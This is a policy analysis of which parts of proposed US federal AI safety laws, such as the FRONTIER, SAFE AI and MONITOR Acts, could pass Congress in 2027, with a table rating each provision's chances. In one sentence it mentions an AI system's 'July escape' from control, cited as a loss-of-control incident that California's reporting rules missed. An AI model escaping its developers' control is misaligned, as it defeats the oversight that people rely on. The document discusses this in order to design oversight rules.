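The biggest gap in the evidence is the hotline, because the private objections made there would show whether Durbin is right to complain that technology companies stop child-safety bills. The lack of any known objection to the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act may mean that nobody minds them enough to object, that offices objected quietly months ago, or that nobody has asked. Public objections are probably a biased sample too, because they are the ones senators were willing to defend. An objection made for a donor or out of spite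 is more likely to stay private, so the reasons on record lean towards free speech, privacy and careful drafting.

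## Which parts of a safety law could pass quickly, and what would be lost

A broad safety bill contains about ten provisions. Some could become law in 2027 with hardly any debate, while others have no quick route. The easy ones mostly put no requirements on AI developers, so supporters of a safety law have to decide whether to pursue them separately, and whether that would help or hurt the rest.

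### The new Congress and the President's veto

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, in a Congress that Democrats control. House Democratic leaders will be able to pass even a broad bill under a special rule without any Republican votes. But in the Senate, a broad bill will need at least four Republican votes for cloture, and any one senator can refuse unanimous consent.

Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House, even if every Democrat voted to override. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to favour light regulation, because President Trump's administration has said it wants nothing heavier.

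The administration has been less consistent than that. An executive order of 2 June 2026 said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration's steps together amount to a de facto licensing regime. In early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Trump might therefore sign a bill that puts his officials' existing demands into law, but he has more reason to veto one that limits their discretion.

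Congress has enacted AI legislation over President Trump's veto once. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and both chambers overrode him. The bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up an office to coordinate federal AI research. An uncontroversial rider can survive a veto because members want the rest of the bill.

### Three bills for 2027

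The Obernolte–Trahan bill, formally the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lori Trahan has since revised it. On 19 November Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a full draft followed on 2 December. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate a day later. Hashim and colleagues compare the three:

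| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal standard | Standards set by the government | Approval before release |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
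| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The last row shows the biggest change from September, when Ted Cruz made preemption a condition of any federal standard. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, welcomed the outline partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not signed on to the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

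The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. In effect, the centre could forbid a company from fully automating AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, when Trump leaves office. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem, but it would also address some Democrats' worry about who would enforce the law.

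### The provisions one by one

In the table, a "good" chance means the provision is more likely than not to become federal law before the next Congress ends in January 2029. "Fair" means about one in three, and "poor" means one in ten or less. These are judgements based on the bills' record so far, and a serious AI disaster would change most of them.

| Provision | Federal bill | Likely objector | Most plausible route | Nearest precedent | Chance |
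|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and commissions | Annual defence bill | Chairs guarding their committees' territory | Rider | AI Futures Steering Committee, 2025 | Good |
| Legal standing and money for the testing centre | House Science Committee text | A senator who wants preemption in return | Rider, or suspension and unanimous consent | Two committee-approved bills that died in 2024 | Good for standing, fair for money |
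| Whistleblower protection | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A senator worried about trade secrets | Suspension and unanimous consent | Antitrust whistleblower law, 2020 | Fair |
| Published safety frameworks | FRONTIER Act | Cruz, over state laws | Committee, then cloture | California's SB 53 | Fair |
| Incident reporting | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act | Cruz; companies, over definitions | Rider | Cyber incident reporting law, 2022 | Fair |
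| Outside audits | FRONTIER Act | Developers; Cruz | Cloture | Illinois's SB 315 | Between fair and poor |
| Access before release | SAFE AI Act | Cruz; the President | Cloture | Voluntary testing agreements | Poor |
| Power to block a model | All three bills for 2027 | Cruz; the President | Cloture | Export controls of June 2026 | Poor |
| Liability | SAFE AI Act; AI LEAD Act | Industry and most Republicans | Cloture | State injury law | Poor |
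| Preemption | FRONTIER Act, July version | Nearly all Democrats; some Republicans | Part of a larger bargain | The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 | Poor |

### Provisions that ask little of developers

Studies are the easiest part to pass, because an agency or Congress itself bears the cost. The Senate could also set up a committee. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November Senator Hickenlooper's office published a letter proposing one alongside the existing committees, with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers, according to Giella.

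The Senate could create a select committee on AI by resolution alone, so neither the House nor Trump could stop it, though an objecting senator could still make the leadership spend floor time on it. The committee would give Congress a staff and a regular place for hearings on AI, which it now lacks. But it could also delay a safety law, because select committees often have no power to send bills to the floor, and senators could answer every demand for a law by pointing to the committee's unfinished work.

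A commerce secretary set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, and a later one could close it. A text that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June would establish it by law under a slightly different name. Funding is a separate problem. CAISI has $15 million a year, and the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) proposed $100 million along with authority to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Even if Congress authorised that sum, the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money every year.

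A competent testing centre is the most valuable provision that could pass quickly, because both parties and the leading companies have reasons to want one. But in 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee each approved a bill to establish CAISI's predecessor in law, and neither was enacted. Sponsors who treat the centre as uncontroversial tend to leave it until the end of a Congress, when it competes with other unfinished business.

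Whistleblower protection is the one provision that binds developers and has a realistic chance of passing by unanimous consent. Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Congress had already passed a similar measure of his, which protects employees who report criminal price-fixing. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in several Congresses before the House approved it under suspension of the rules in December 2020. Whistleblower protection requires no new action from employers, and few senators would want to defend a company that fired an engineer for reporting a danger.

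Opponents will object over trade secrets and over who counts as a whistleblower, and California's sponsors gave way on the second point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July version of the bill for giving employees no way to report violations. A package from the Office of Senator Blackburn would have the Department of Homeland Security take anonymous reports from developers' employees. Anonymity helps employees who are afraid to come forward, but it doesn't protect those whom the company identifies anyway.

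### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, six of them American state bills, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. Companies that already do this for California will spend little to do it under a federal law, so the gain from a federal law depends on what it adds. California's law lets each company choose its own commitments. The July FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A bill without the minimum requirements and daily fines might pass faster, but it would do little more than require nationwide what the largest developers already publish.

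Incident reporting has the most instructive federal precedent. In March 2022 the Senate passed a bill by unanimous consent that would make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks. Two weeks later a version became law as a rider to a spending bill. Four years later the reporting duty still did not work, because the government had not settled which incidents companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the rules were still unsettled when it criticised a proposed framework for frontier AI.

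Speed alone doesn't explain why Congress left the hard definition to an agency. Committees had held hearings and a markup on the idea in 2021, and Congress could have made the same choice after a month of floor debate. The FRONTIER Act at least attempts to define the term. The sponsors' summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning injury. California's injury condition helped keep OpenAI's July escape out of the state's mandatory reports. If the FRONTIER Act's full definition also has no injury requirement, this clause would be more useful than most of the published frameworks.

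Mandatory audits seemed to have no chance of passing in 2025, but Illinois now requires independent evaluation, and the White House has told developers to hire auditors. A senator who objects to audits in 2027 will be objecting to something the administration has asked for. But a company can drop a voluntary auditor whose findings it dislikes, and the White House can withdraw its request.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. That organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time.

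The weak point is the test for whether a model is safe enough, which, according to the summary, is whether its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases can make almost any risk look acceptable by that test, and the verifier who would have to disagree depends on developers for work. The sponsors saw part of this problem, since they would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

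### Access, blocking and liability

CAISI already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CSIS reports. Congress could write those agreements into law quickly, perhaps in the same rider that establishes the centre. The extensive compulsory access in the SAFE AI Act would be harder to pass quickly, because it gives senators who worry about trade secrets or federal power much more to object to. Under that bill, evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as public release. Testing before internal use would close the gap in Mark Warner's bill, which counted its 45 days back from release.

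All three bills for 2027 would give the government power to stop a dangerous model, and this provision most needs a real debate. The July FRONTIER Act shows how detailed the choices are. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

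This only partly meets Cruz's demand for "independent judges", because the secretary would act first. The older Hawley and Blumenthal bill also includes a deployment ban, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.

The July FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe by any means outside the act. Companies might come to like that clause, because the administration now acts through export controls and private requests, while the statute would give them deadlines, written reasons and access to a court. Those limits on the administration also give Trump his strongest motive to veto the bill. Developers could conceivably accept a blocking power in order to limit it, but that bargain would need months of negotiation, and a single determined objector could stop it.

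A liability provision could not pass quickly, because trial lawyers, insurers and the whole technology industry would have a stake in the wording. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is close to what Paul Ohm recommended to the Senate in September. Supporters can still protect existing state injury law without a vote, by keeping any federal bill from weakening it. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for a rule that obeying federal requirements does not give immunity from state claims.

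### Preemption as the price of the rest

No bill to override (preempt) state AI laws will pass quietly, and the drafts have been moving away from doing so. The FRONTIER Act began in June as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which contained the three-year pause on state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". By July the sponsors had narrowed the clause to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. By December Trahan had dropped the clause for states with stronger laws.

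Each cut made the bill easier for Democrats to support but less useful to the Republicans whose votes it needs. Four Republican senators might accept a federal law that leaves state laws alone, but Cruz is unlikely to be one of them, and companies that want a single national rule would have less reason to lobby other Republicans. The most plausible bargain for a broad law still seems to be one that preempts state laws only on the three subjects in the July bill, in exchange for binding federal duties on the same three. It would have to go through committee and cloture.

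### Whether more debate makes better laws

The case against quick passage rests on the assumption that hearings, markups and debate improve a law. The evidence for this is limited, partly because there is no agreed way to measure a law's quality.

Gary Mucciaroni and Paul Quirk, in *Deliberative Choices* (2006), checked claims that members made in floor debates on welfare, the estate tax and telecommunications against what experts knew. Members often exaggerated or got the facts wrong, and they sometimes repeated claims after they had been rebutted, though the Senate's debates were better informed than the House's. This is a reason to think little is lost when a deepfake bill passes without its 40 minutes of floor debate.

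Durability is easier to measure. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) tracked how soon Congress amended major laws from the 1950s onwards, and found that those passed under divided government were more likely to be amended. The next Congress will work under divided government, so any AI law it passes may be amended soon. But amendment is an ambiguous measure, since Congress may be repairing a bad law or updating a good one. Neither study isolates the effect of hearings or markups. That would be hard to do because leaders hold the most hearings and markups on the most difficult bills, which would probably need the most repairs however well Congress debated them.

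The FRONTIER Act is a better guide because its sponsors published a draft, took criticism and published a new version about seven weeks later, though it is only one case. They cut the bill to its main parts, narrowed preemption and added the emergency power. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, had doubted the first draft but praised the second for its "strong auditing provisions". Trahan credited the critics' "rigorous, good-faith feedback" in a release carried by Capitol Releases. Open drafting is meant to allow this kind of criticism and revision, which a bill that goes straight to a hotline does not get in public.

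The process also missed some problems and may have introduced others. The first draft protected whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the July bill does not. The official who would write the rules, license the auditors and receive the incident reports appears in one line of the definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong.

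The threshold is a worse problem. The July bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its summary includes a power for the under secretary to raise that figure but none to lower it. Few public models seem to have crossed the threshold so far. If developers keep getting more capability out of less computation, the law would cover fewer of the dangerous models each year, and the under secretary could not lower the threshold in response. Someone would probably point this out at a markup, but if the bill were hotlined, catching it would depend on a staff member with a few hours to read.

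Openness also matters because private talks can overlook the objections of people who are absent. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) faults Chuck Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in off-the-record meetings in 2023. Those meetings produced no broad law, though public ones might have failed too. The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that private talks suit bargaining, but its removal system also shows what they overlook.

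### The argument over taking small laws first

One camp favours passing whatever safety measures can get through. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked in September for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Experience in the states partly supports him. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones became law and Congress then borrowed from them. The July FRONTIER Act uses California's threshold for a catastrophe and would give a federal regulator something to build on. A testing centre with a budget and trained staff would also make any later safety law work better.

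The best objection to copying a modest law is that its gaps are copied too, including a definition of an incident that failed its first test. A small law can also contain terms that prevent larger ones. If Congress had passed the June draft immediately, states would have been unable to regulate AI development for three years, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would have been trying to amend a law that companies had just adjusted to.

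The other camp fears that a small law would use up the attention that a large one needs. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that a federal framework must at least include binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. The coalition argued that transparency alone "will continue to fall short". Their fear is reasonable, because Mike Johnson used a voluntary accord to put off legislation, and a law requiring companies to publish safety frameworks would be a stronger justification for delay.

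The record of the past two years shows little sign that weak safety laws crowd out stronger ones. Gavin Newsom signed a modest law and within a year was asking for a much stronger one. Proposals in Congress grew stricter from June to December, but none had become law, so they don't show what would have happened after a weak law passed. The risk of crowding out also depends on the provision. Few people would claim that a study or a whistleblower law has dealt with catastrophic risk, but a law with "frontier" and "safety" in its title could easily be presented that way, so supporters should be slower to accept a weak version of it. Holding out for the whole package is risky too, because the minimum terms in the September letter include three provisions that each have at best a fair chance of passing.

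A disaster could make both camps' calculations obsolete. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took 45 days to enact the Patriot Act, which broadly expanded surveillance powers and passed the Senate 98 to 1. An AI catastrophe could produce a law as quickly, with emergency powers nobody had examined. This is the strongest argument for holding hearings now on bills that cannot yet pass. Beyer says his group is still collecting comments on its text, and a bill already amended in committee would be a better starting point than whatever an agency had ready.

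But leaders may not choose a good draft. In October 2001 the House Judiciary Committee amended its version of the Patriot Act and approved it 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it with a different text before the floor vote. Members had also insisted that 16 of the act's sections expire after four years, so that Congress would have to review them in calmer conditions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would have its whole system of AI regulation expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is too long to leave the first mistakes in a law written in a panic, especially in a field where Hashim already thinks 18 months is a very long wait.
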